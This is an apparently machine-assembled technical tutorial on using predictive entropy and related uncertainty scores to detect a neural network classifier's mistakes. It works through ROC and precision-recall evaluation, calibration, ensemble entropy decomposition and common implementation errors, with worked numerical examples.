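# Detecting a Classifier's Mistakes with Predictive Entropy: ROC and Precision-Recall Evaluation

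## The task of finding a classifier's mistakes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and by default they return an answer for every input, even when that answer is little better than a guess. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, is the task of deciding whether an answer is wrong. It uses an uncertainty score, a number computed alongside the answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A common choice is predictive entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. To test a score, researchers run the classifier on inputs whose true classes they know and measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, usually with two graphs, the ROC curve and the precision-recall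 curve.

### From logits to a predicted class

The last layer of a classification network outputs one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, negative ones included. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes the numbers add up to one. The results are the softmax probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

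A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and deer might produce logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for one photograph. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, which sum to 11.212. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for deer. The network predicts "cat", with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.66.

Two properties of this arithmetic matter later. First, the exponential grows so fast that a modest change in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. Raising the cat logit from 2.0 to 3.0, for example, changes them to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this as a reason why softmax probabilities are often high. Second, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes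 nothing. The probabilities also always sum to one over cat, dog and deer, even if the photograph shows a teapot.

### Labelling predictions wrong or right

Misclassification detection adds a second classification problem on top of the first. This second problem has only two classes, however many the network chooses among. Each prediction on a test set is labeled "right" if it matches the true class and "wrong" if it doesn't. If the photograph above shows a dog, the prediction "cat" is wrong, and it would still be wrong if the network had given "cat" a probability of 0.99.

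The label depends on both the photograph and the network. If a second network classifies the same dog correctly, the photograph gets the other label for that network. Assigning the label also requires the true class, which is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the detector has to rely on the uncertainty score alone.

Predictions whose score lies above a chosen threshold are flagged, and the rest are accepted. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which studies networks that take several kinds of input at once, states the same rule in terms of confidence, the reverse of uncertainty. A prediction counts as correct if its confidence reaches the threshold and as misclassified otherwise.

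Each prediction then has one of four outcomes. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images, an error rate of 7.08%. The table shows how many predictions have each outcome when the 1,000 or 5,000 with the highest entropy are flagged.

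| Outcome | Prediction | Flagged? | 1,000 flags | 5,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | wrong | yes | 427 | 700 |
| False negative | wrong | no | 281 | 8 |
| False positive | right | yes | 573 | 4,300 |
| True negative | right | no | 8,719 | 4,992 |

Flagging 1,000 images catches 427 mistakes, compared with about 71 if the images were chosen at random, but misses 281. Flagging 5,000 misses only 8 mistakes but also flags 4,300 correctly classified images. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a missed mistake is relative to a needless check. This differs between users, which is a good reason to evaluate a score over all thresholds at once.

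Papers differ on which class they call positive. In the table, wrong predictions are the positive class. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use correct predictions instead, so their true positive is a correct prediction that passes the threshold. The choice changes the area under the precision-recall curve but not the area under the ROC curve.

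What happens to a flagged prediction depends on the application. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a medical model that should pass difficult cases to a doctor but instead gives a confident diagnosis. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that handing over only the doubtful cases still saves most of the human work, because people decide only a small share of the inputs. In Gogulapati's test, someone who looked at a tenth of the images would see 60% of the mistakes. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, add the option of ignoring an uncertain prediction.

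In a car, there may be no time to ask a person to check a prediction. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, discusses the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, in which, according to the company, the vision system mistook the white side of a truck for bright sky. Corbière argues that a system that assigned high uncertainty to such errors could have raised an alarm or returned control to the driver. This holds only if the uncertainty score would have been high for that image. The score doesn't help when the network gives a wrong answer a probability near one, and only testing can show how often that happens.

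### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of all the predictions it makes at 0.7, about 70% should be right. Misclassification detection depends only on how predictions are ranked by uncertainty. Squaring every (non-negative) uncertainty score, for example, would destroy its meaning as a probability but would not change the ranking. So a network can be badly overconfident and still rank its errors well, and Gogulapati's is a clear case. On 1,000 held-out images, its average MSP was 0.981 while its accuracy was 92.4%. Yet on the test set its entropy has an AUROC of 0.923, meaning that a random wrong prediction has a higher entropy than a random right one about 92% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found the same pattern ten years earlier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their network gave its wrong predictions an average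 probability of 86%, but it gave its right predictions even higher probabilities.

A classifier can also be well calibrated but rank its mistakes poorly. If it is right 93% of the time and assigns a probability of 0.93 to every prediction, its calibration is perfect, but its ranking is worthless because every score is the same. In a milder example from a real experiment, Gogulapati fitted two formulas that estimate the chance of error, one from MSP and entropy and one that also used the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of its predicted class. The formula with the distance had a smaller calibration error (0.019 against 0.026) but a clearly worse AUROC (0.881 against 0.924). The difference in calibration error is small enough to be noise, as Gogulapati says, but the difference in AUROC is too large to be noise, at least on that test set and for that one trained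 network.

Repairing calibration can change the ranking of inputs. The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. Corbière writes that this leaves the ranking unchanged, which is true with two classes but not always with three or more, because the new MSP also depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other classes. For example, logits of (2, 1, −10) give an MSP of 0.73, and logits of (2, 0.2, 0.2) give 0.75. Halving all the logits changes these values to 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs.

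### Inputs from outside the training distribution

Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing such inputs. It labels each input by where it came from, whereas misclassification detection labels it by whether the prediction was wrong. The two labels can disagree in both directions. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. A photograph of an ape from a breed missing from the training data is arguably an outlier, but the classifier may well get it right. An ordinary bear that the classifier takes for an ape is a mistake but not an outlier. The labels have to agree only when the input belongs to a class the network was never trained on, such as a meerkat, because every class it can predict is wrong.

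The causes differ too. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where classes overlap or the model is too simple to tell them apart, from novelty, where the input resembles nothing in the training data. A score that detects one well may detect the other poorly. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from both fields in 2022 and found that those designed for out-of-distribution detection did best mainly on images from an entirely foreign context, and did worse than plain softmax scores on most other kinds of failure. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that detectors based on a network's internal features still consistently do worse than MSP when applied to failure prediction.

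A change in training can also improve one ability while worsening the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one ResNet-18 in the standard way on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, and another with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of training images into one another. CutMix made the network better at telling its familiar photographs from handwritten digits, but it also raised the average error rate among the familiar photographs whose predictions a user would accept. Li and colleagues conclude that a deployed system should use two scores, each with its own threshold, first to decide whether an input is of a familiar kind and then, if it is, whether to trust the predicted label. That seems right for a system that will receive unfamiliar inputs and also misclassify some familiar ones. A good result on one of these tasks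 is no evidence about the other.

### Selective classification

Selective classification uses the same score and threshold but focuses on the predictions that are not flagged. The system accepts a prediction when the score is low enough and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Flagging 1,000 of Gogulapati's 10,000 images gives a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 281 in 9,000, or 3.1%. Flagging 5,000 gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 0.16%.

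Selective risk depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its score, whereas AUROC, as used in misclassification detection, measures only how well the score separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions. Suppose another network has an error rate of 2% and a score that is random noise. Its selective risk is about 2% at any coverage, so at 90% coverage it beats Gogulapati's network, even though its score doesn't help find mistakes. Someone choosing a system to deploy will usually care about selective risk, while AUROC is useful for studying uncertainty scores on one fixed network.

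### From Chow's reject option to the 2016 baseline

The idea of abstaining is much older than deep learning. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should abstain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. The rule weighs the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for abstaining. If these are 1 and 0.2, the system should abstain whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds 0.2. If the probabilities in the cat example were exact, the system should abstain on the version with 0.66 on "cat", which has a 0.34 chance of error, and answer on the version with 0.84, which has a 0.16 chance.

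Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function, the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly rejects additional inputs that each have a chance of error equal to the threshold, so adding up the error from each such step gives the error rate without any labelled examples.

All of this assumes that the system knows the true class probabilities. A neural network only estimates them, and an overconfident network's estimates are too high, so a rejection cost of 0.2 no longer translates into a threshold of 0.2. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best strategy has the same form whether the user fixes the rejection cost, as Chow did, a maximum selective risk, or a minimum coverage. The strategy is to accept inputs with low expected risk, reject those with high expected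 risk, and, if necessary, choose at random at the boundary. An uncertainty score only needs to rank inputs by expected risk to support this strategy, which is the theoretical reason for judging scores by their ranking.

Whether a real network's score comes near that order has to be tested, and Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for doing so on deep networks. They treated "error and success prediction" as a separate problem from out-of-distribution detection, and used MSP as the score on image, text and speech tasks. They also explained why accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. Mistakes are rare, so a detector that never flags anything can still have high accuracy. On Gogulapati's test set, it would be right 92.92% of the time. They instead reported the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, and MSP did much better than chance on both. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* still calls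 MSP the canonical baseline for failure prediction.

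## Computing predictive entropy

An uncertainty score has to be a single number, but a classifier outputs one probability per class. Predictive entropy combines all of them. For softmax probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The quantity $-\log p_k$ is small for a likely class and large for an unlikely one. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The table gives three predictions over three classes.

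| Prediction | Probabilities | Entropy in nats | Entropy in bits | Divided by log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.161 | 0.10 |
| Two-way | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.63 |
| Flat | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.585 | 1.00 |

For the confident prediction, the sum is 0.98 × 0.020 + 2 × 0.01 × 4.605, and over four-fifths of it comes from the two unlikely classes. For the photograph with a predicted "cat" probability of 0.66, the entropy is 0.85 nats. Raising the cat logit to 3.0 lowers the entropy to 0.54 nats.

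The two-way prediction contains a zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Since $p \log p$ shrinks to zero as $p$ does, the convention is to set $0 \log 0 = 0$, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) does. A computer won't follow this convention unless the programmer tells it to. It multiplies zero by minus infinity, gets "not a number", and the whole sum is lost. This happens with real networks, because rounding can turn a very small probability into an exact zero. One fix is to add a tiny constant inside the logarithm. A cleaner one is to work from the logits. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the entropy is also

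$$H(p) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k$$

which never takes the logarithm of a probability. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them first keeps the exponentials from overflowing and leaves the entropy unchanged.

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) uses natural logarithms, while *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) uses base 2. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same.

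Dividing by $\log K$ scales the score to between 0 and 1. For one classifier this is again a constant factor, but it matters when comparing classifiers with different numbers of classes. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.693 nats however many classes there are. After division by $\log K$, this becomes 1.00 with two classes, 0.30 with ten and 0.10 with a thousand. A threshold chosen for a ten-class network therefore doesn't mean the same thing for a thousand-class network, with or without the division.

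### Single networks, ensembles and Dirichlet networks

A single network computes the logits in one pass per input, and the predictive entropy is the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Other models produce several sets of probabilities for the same input, or a distribution over such sets, which must be reduced to one set before the entropy is computed.

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's hidden units to zero at each training step. Software normally switches it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same photograph through the network many times. Each pass drops different units and so gives slightly different probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout requires no change to training, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) still uses it as one of its two main methods.

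A deep ensemble consists of separate networks trained from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that five members are common and that adding more brings diminishing returns. They also explain that ensemble members usually disagree more than dropout passes do because separately trained networks settle on distinct solutions, whereas dropout passes all stay close to a single one.

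For both methods, the predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Here $M$ is the number of members or passes, and $p^{(m)}$ holds the probabilities from member $m$. The averaging has to come after the softmax. Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging logits instead shifts the confidence of the result, and the shift can be large. If one member outputs (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.4, 0.6), the averaged probabilities are (0.695, 0.305), with an entropy of 0.615 nats. Averaging the logits gives (0.89, 0.11), with an entropy of 0.346 nats, because the confident member's extreme logit dominates the average.

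A third kind of model outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. Its parameters are positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ with sum $\alpha_0$. Its mean gives class $k$ the probability $\alpha_k / \alpha_0$, and the predictive entropy is the entropy of this mean. For a fixed mean, a larger $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around the mean but leaves the predictive entropy unchanged. With two classes, $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = (100, 100)$ both have the mean (0.5, 0.5) and an entropy of 0.693 nats, although the first distribution is uniform over probabilities from 0 to 1 and the second has nearly all its weight close to 0.5.

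Malinin and Gales point out that if $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the Dirichlet's mean is exactly the softmax, so an ordinary classifier can be viewed as a Dirichlet network. Its $\alpha_0$ has no meaning, however, because the standard training loss depends only on the mean. To give $\alpha_0$ a meaning, they trained networks to output a sharp Dirichlet for familiar inputs and a flat one for inputs outside the training distribution.

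They also used a score that does depend on $\alpha_0$, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet itself:

$$h = -\int p(\mu) \ln p(\mu)\, d\mu$$

where $\mu$ runs over all possible sets of class probabilities and $p(\mu)$ is their density. It is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. Unlike ordinary entropy it can be negative: in the two-class example it is 0 for $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and about −1.9 for $\alpha = (100, 100)$. Its values are therefore not comparable with those of predictive entropy, even though both are in nats.

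### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

An ensemble's averaged prediction can be spread out because each member is undecided or because the members disagree. A short derivation separates the two. Writing out one of the averages in $H(\bar p)$ gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \sum_{k} p_k^{(m)} \log \bar p_k$$

Since $\log \bar p_k = \log p_k^{(m)} - \log \left( p_k^{(m)} / \bar p_k \right)$, this equals

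$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{expected member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \sum_{k} p_k^{(m)} \log \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The inner sum in the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a member from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the member's probabilities equal the average. So mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The name comes from a second interpretation. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws a class from that member's probabilities. Mutual information is how much the class reveals, on average, about which member was picked. In practice, people compute it by subtracting the expected member entropy from the total.

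Two small ensembles show the difference.

| Ensemble | Members | Total entropy | Expected member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Undecided | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Predictive entropy can't tell these ensembles apart, because it depends only on the averaged probabilities and these are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. For a Dirichlet network the average runs over the whole distribution instead of over members, and there is an exact formula for the expected entropy:

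$$\psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\, \psi(\alpha_k + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, available in most numerical libraries. With $\alpha = (1, 1)$ it gives 0.5 nats, leaving 0.193 for mutual information. With $\alpha = (100, 100)$ the values are 0.691 and 0.002.

Someone who only has to decide whether to accept a prediction may treat both ensembles alike, since the averaged probability of an error is 0.5 either way. The distinction matters more in active learning, where the task is to choose which inputs people should label next. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that choosing by total entropy directs labelling effort to inputs that are simply noisy, from which the model can't learn much.

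An older experiment by Malinin and Gales shows the same confusion in out-of-distribution detection. They used entropy to tell MNIST digits from OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.988 on clean images, but this fell to 0.584 when they added strong noise to the digits in both training and testing, because familiar inputs then had high entropy too. The differential entropy of their Dirichlet network still had an AUROC of 0.998. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg also warned that predictive entropy can be actively misleading as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

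### Entropy as a proxy for the chance of error

Predictive entropy depends only on the model's predicted probabilities, not on the true class. For example, swapping the names "cat" and "dog" in a good network's list of classes leaves every entropy unchanged but turns nearly every correct prediction of a cat or a dog into a mistake. Entropy is therefore only a proxy for the chance of error, and it is a good one only to the extent that the probabilities carry information about the true class.

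Detavernier and De Bock show that one minus the probability of the predicted class equals the chance of error in the ideal case, where the model's distribution is the same as the one that generates the test data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that entropy estimates the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. This is related to the chance of error but isn't the same quantity, which is one reason to compare entropy with MSP. They add that the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate, since it relies on the model's own predicted distribution.

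The size of the missing part is easy to see in a framework by Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. Their ideal measure of uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities $p$ and the true ones $q$:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a network outputs $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ for an input whose true probabilities are $q = (0.5, 0.5)$. The entropy $H(p)$ is 0.325 nats, but the ideal measure is 0.693. The difference of 0.368 is the divergence between model and truth, which cannot be computed without knowing $q$. Using $H(p)$ alone treats $p$ as if it were $q$, which sets the divergence to zero. An ensemble's average is also only an approximation of $q$, though it may be a better one than a single network's output.

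None of this makes entropy useless, as Gogulapati's overconfident network showed, but the formula alone could not have predicted that network's good ranking.

### Do the two parts measure data and model uncertainty?

Many papers call the expected member entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the data that no amount of learning could remove, and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, meaning the model's lack of knowledge. Researchers dispute whether these names are appropriate, though they agree on the algebra of the split.

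*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why predictive entropy can be split into two parts. If we knew which ensemble member was correct, there would be no uncertainty about the model, and the entropy of that member's prediction would be a natural measure of the randomness in the data. Since we don't know which member is correct, it makes sense to average this entropy over all members. The rest of the predictive entropy is then due to not knowing which member is correct.

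The practical case for mutual information is also reasonable. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but keeps it because of its conceptual foundation and its success in active learning and in detecting errors and outliers. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026), which deals with predicting numbers rather than classes, adds that mutual information responds to the full shape of each member's prediction and so detects disagreements that comparing variances misses. The split remains in use, for example in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), which applies it to finite ensembles in the form derived above.

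Wimmer, Sale and colleagues made the best-known case against the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). They represent complete ignorance about a two-class problem by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which is the Dirichlet with $\alpha = (1, 1)$. One would expect this uncertainty to be almost entirely epistemic, yet mutual information accounts for only 28% of the total. It accounts for 100% when half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, even though this rules out every probability between 0 and 1. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

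Their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. In three of four cases, the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part fell as the data grew, which suggests that it had included some epistemic uncertainty. When they shrank the MNIST digits to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the deep ensemble's epistemic part stayed very low. Total entropy changed roughly as expected throughout, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses only predictive entropy.

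Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that mutual information conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. In the proof, inputs are either 0 or 1, and all the training data have input 0, with labels that are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, also a fair coin flip, determines the label at input 1. The mutual information between the hidden bit and that label is $\log 2$, which is all of the uncertainty about the label, and it stays at $\log 2$ however many training examples are added. A single label from input 1 would remove it. Mutual information therefore measures this uncertainty as epistemic even though it doesn't fit the definition.

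Young also shows that the disagreement in a real ensemble can depend on how its members were trained rather than on what the data leave undetermined. If training drives all members to the same answer, the disagreement falls to zero even when the true epistemic uncertainty is large. If training only makes each member fit a fixed data set exactly, the disagreement reflects the members' random starting weights, and a training parameter sets its scale.

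Bickford Smith and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They view mutual information as an estimate, often a poor one, of how far entropy would fall with unlimited data. Yet it beats predictive entropy at choosing data in active learning. They suggest this is because it tracks how much the next few labels would reveal about the model's parameters, which is what matters over a short horizon.

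*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops one proposed replacement, which splits the variance of each class separately. The aleatoric part is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of $p$ between them. For the disagreeing ensemble these are 0.09 and 0.16. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split on the grounds that it avoids the objections to mutual information. It avoids some of them. For example, moving all the members' probabilities by the same amount leaves the epistemic part unchanged. But the epistemic part is still larger for conflict than for ignorance. It is 1/12 for the learner that knows nothing and 1/4 for the members that are certain of opposite classes.

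The critics seem right about the names. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, which is the safest reading. Expected member entropy measures how spread out each member's prediction is, on average, and mutual information measures how much those predictions differ from one another. Experiments are needed to determine which quantity is best at finding an ensemble's mistakes.

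### Implementation mistakes

Several common programming errors produce plausible numbers and no error message.

Averaging the members' entropies instead of their probabilities gives the expected member entropy, not the total entropy. For the disagreeing ensemble, the result is 0.325 instead of 0.693, and if two members assign probability 1 to opposite classes, the score is zero. This mistake never raises the score, and it lowers the score most where the members disagree most.

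The choice of logarithm base does not affect the ranking if every entropy uses the same base, but subtracting entropies with different bases gives a wrong result. If the total is in bits and the member entropies are in nats, the undecided ensemble gets a mutual information of 1.000 − 0.693 = 0.307, when it should be 0 because its members agree perfectly. Copying a threshold from a paper that uses another base causes a similar error.

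Monte Carlo dropout fails silently if dropout is off. In common software, switching a network to evaluation mode turns dropout off, so every pass gives the same probabilities and the predictive entropy is that of the single network. A sign of this error is that the mutual information is zero for every input, apart from rounding. Only the dropout layers should be switched back to training mode, because switching the whole network can also change other layers, such as batch normalization, which would then use statistics from the current batch of test images.

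If a network already ends in a softmax and the evaluation code adds another, the softmax is applied twice. The second softmax treats the probabilities as logits, and because they differ by at most 1, its output is nearly uniform. With ten classes, even a probability of exactly 1 becomes 0.23, and the other classes get 0.085 each. The entropy is then 2.23 nats out of a possible 2.30. The predicted class doesn't change, so the accuracy looks normal.

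Applying softmax twice by mistake can change the ranking of the entropies as well as their scale, which can alter the AUROC. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) have an entropy of 0.673 nats and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) have 0.819. After a second softmax, the entropies are 1.070 and 1.062, so the order is reversed. Checking the lowest entropy on the test set usually exposes the mistake, because a good classifier on an easy data set should have some predictions with an entropy close to zero.

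## Entropy compared with other scores from one prediction

Predictive entropy is one of several uncertainty scores that can be computed from a single set of logits alone. The fairest way to compare them is on the same predictions from one trained classifier. The mistakes and the error rate are then the same for every score, so any difference in the results comes from how the scores order the inputs.

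### The rival scores

The simplest rival is one minus MSP. It uses the probability of the predicted class and ignores how the network divides the rest.

The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities (the softmax margin) or the two highest logits (the logit margin). A larger margin means a more confident prediction, so its negative serves as the uncertainty score. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, trace the use of the logit margin for rejecting doubtful predictions to a 1990 system by Le Cun and colleagues.

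In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) proposed the score one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. If the true class follows the network's probabilities, this score is the chance that a label drawn at random from those probabilities is wrong.

Energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, designed it to spot unfamiliar inputs, but *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) lists it with MSP and DOCTOR as three widely used scores for misclassification detection.

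The table gives all of these for the cat photograph with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1.

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One minus MSP | $1 - p_{\max}$ | 0.34 |
| One minus softmax margin | $1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$ | 0.58 |
| Minus logit margin | $-(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})$ | −1.00 |
| DOCTOR | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.50 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.85 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | −2.42 |

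Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and likewise for the logits. Adding 5 to all three logits changes the energy to −7.42 and leaves every other score as it was. Liu and colleagues state the relation exactly:

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{(1)} + E$$

where $E$ is the energy. Unlike MSP, energy therefore also depends on the overall level of the logits.

The overall level of the logits can help identify unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues show an example in which a network gave a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number almost the same MSP (1.00 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). The level can mislead when the goal is to find mistakes among familiar inputs. Logits of (10, 9.9, 0) are nearly a tie and give an MSP of 0.525 and an energy of −10.6, while logits of (5, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.987 and an energy of −5.0.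 Higher energy is supposed to mean more doubt, so energy ranks the near-tie as the safer prediction.

### With two classes, most of the scores are equivalent

If there are only two classes and the higher probability is $m$, the other is $1 - m$, so every score computed from the probabilities depends only on $m$. Entropy is $-m \log m - (1-m) \log(1-m)$, and its slope, $\log \frac{1-m}{m}$, is negative whenever $m$ exceeds one half. The DOCTOR score is $2m(1-m)$, the softmax margin is $2m - 1$, and the logit margin is $\log \frac{m}{1-m}$. As $m$ rises, entropy and the DOCTOR score fall and both margins rise.

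On a two-class task, entropy, MSP, both margins and DOCTOR therefore rank the inputs in the same order, so their ROC and precision-recall curves are identical. Only energy can produce different curves. Choosing among the other scores requires no experiment, and a paper that reports different AUROCs for them has made a computational error.

Granese and colleagues tested DOCTOR on IMDb, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative, and reported an AUROC of 0.844 for DOCTOR and 0.837 for MSP. These should be equal, because the two scores rank predictions identically when there are only two classes. They also define a variant of DOCTOR that is a rescaled MSP, so it ranks predictions as MSP does for any number of classes. Yet on CIFAR-10 they reported 0.685 for that variant and 0.938 for MSP. The most likely cause is that they drew the curves from a limited set of thresholds, since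 they note that the range of thresholds can affect the results.

### With more classes, they can disagree

With three or more classes, the network can divide the remaining probability in different ways, which affects each score differently. In the table below, a higher number always means more uncertainty. The last two rows come from *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026), which uses them to show that MSP and margin can disagree.

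| Prediction | Probabilities | One minus MSP | One minus softmax margin | DOCTOR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Scattered | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
| Close rival | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Distant rivals | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If the probabilities are true, the even split is wrong 50% of the time and the scattered prediction 40% of the time. Entropy still gives the scattered prediction a much higher score, because entropy rises with the number of classes that remain plausible. DOCTOR also ranks this pair incorrectly. The softmax margin ranks it correctly but wrongly ranks the close rival as riskier in Kuboyama's pair, where the prediction with a close rival is wrong 40% of the time and the one with distant rivals 45%. Entropy, DOCTOR and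 MSP all rank that pair correctly.

### The best ranking when the probabilities are true

MSP gets both pairs right, and it always will if the network's probabilities match the true ones. In that case, the chance that the classifier is wrong on input $x$ is $r(x) = 1 - p_{\max}(x)$.

Suppose a detector may flag $n$ inputs. The expected number of mistakes among them is the sum of their $r(x)$, which is largest when the detector flags the $n$ inputs with the highest $r(x)$. For example, replacing a flagged input that has a 10% chance of error with an unflagged one that has a 40% chance raises the expected number of mistakes caught by 0.3 and lowers the expected number of false alarms by the same amount. So for every $n$, ranking by one minus MSP catches the most mistakes and raises the fewest false alarms in expectation.

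For any given number of flags, one minus MSP therefore has a true positive rate at least as high as any other score's and a false positive rate at least as low, so no other score's ROC curve can rise above its curve. Its precision and recall are also at least as high for each number of flags, so the same is true of the precision-recall curve.

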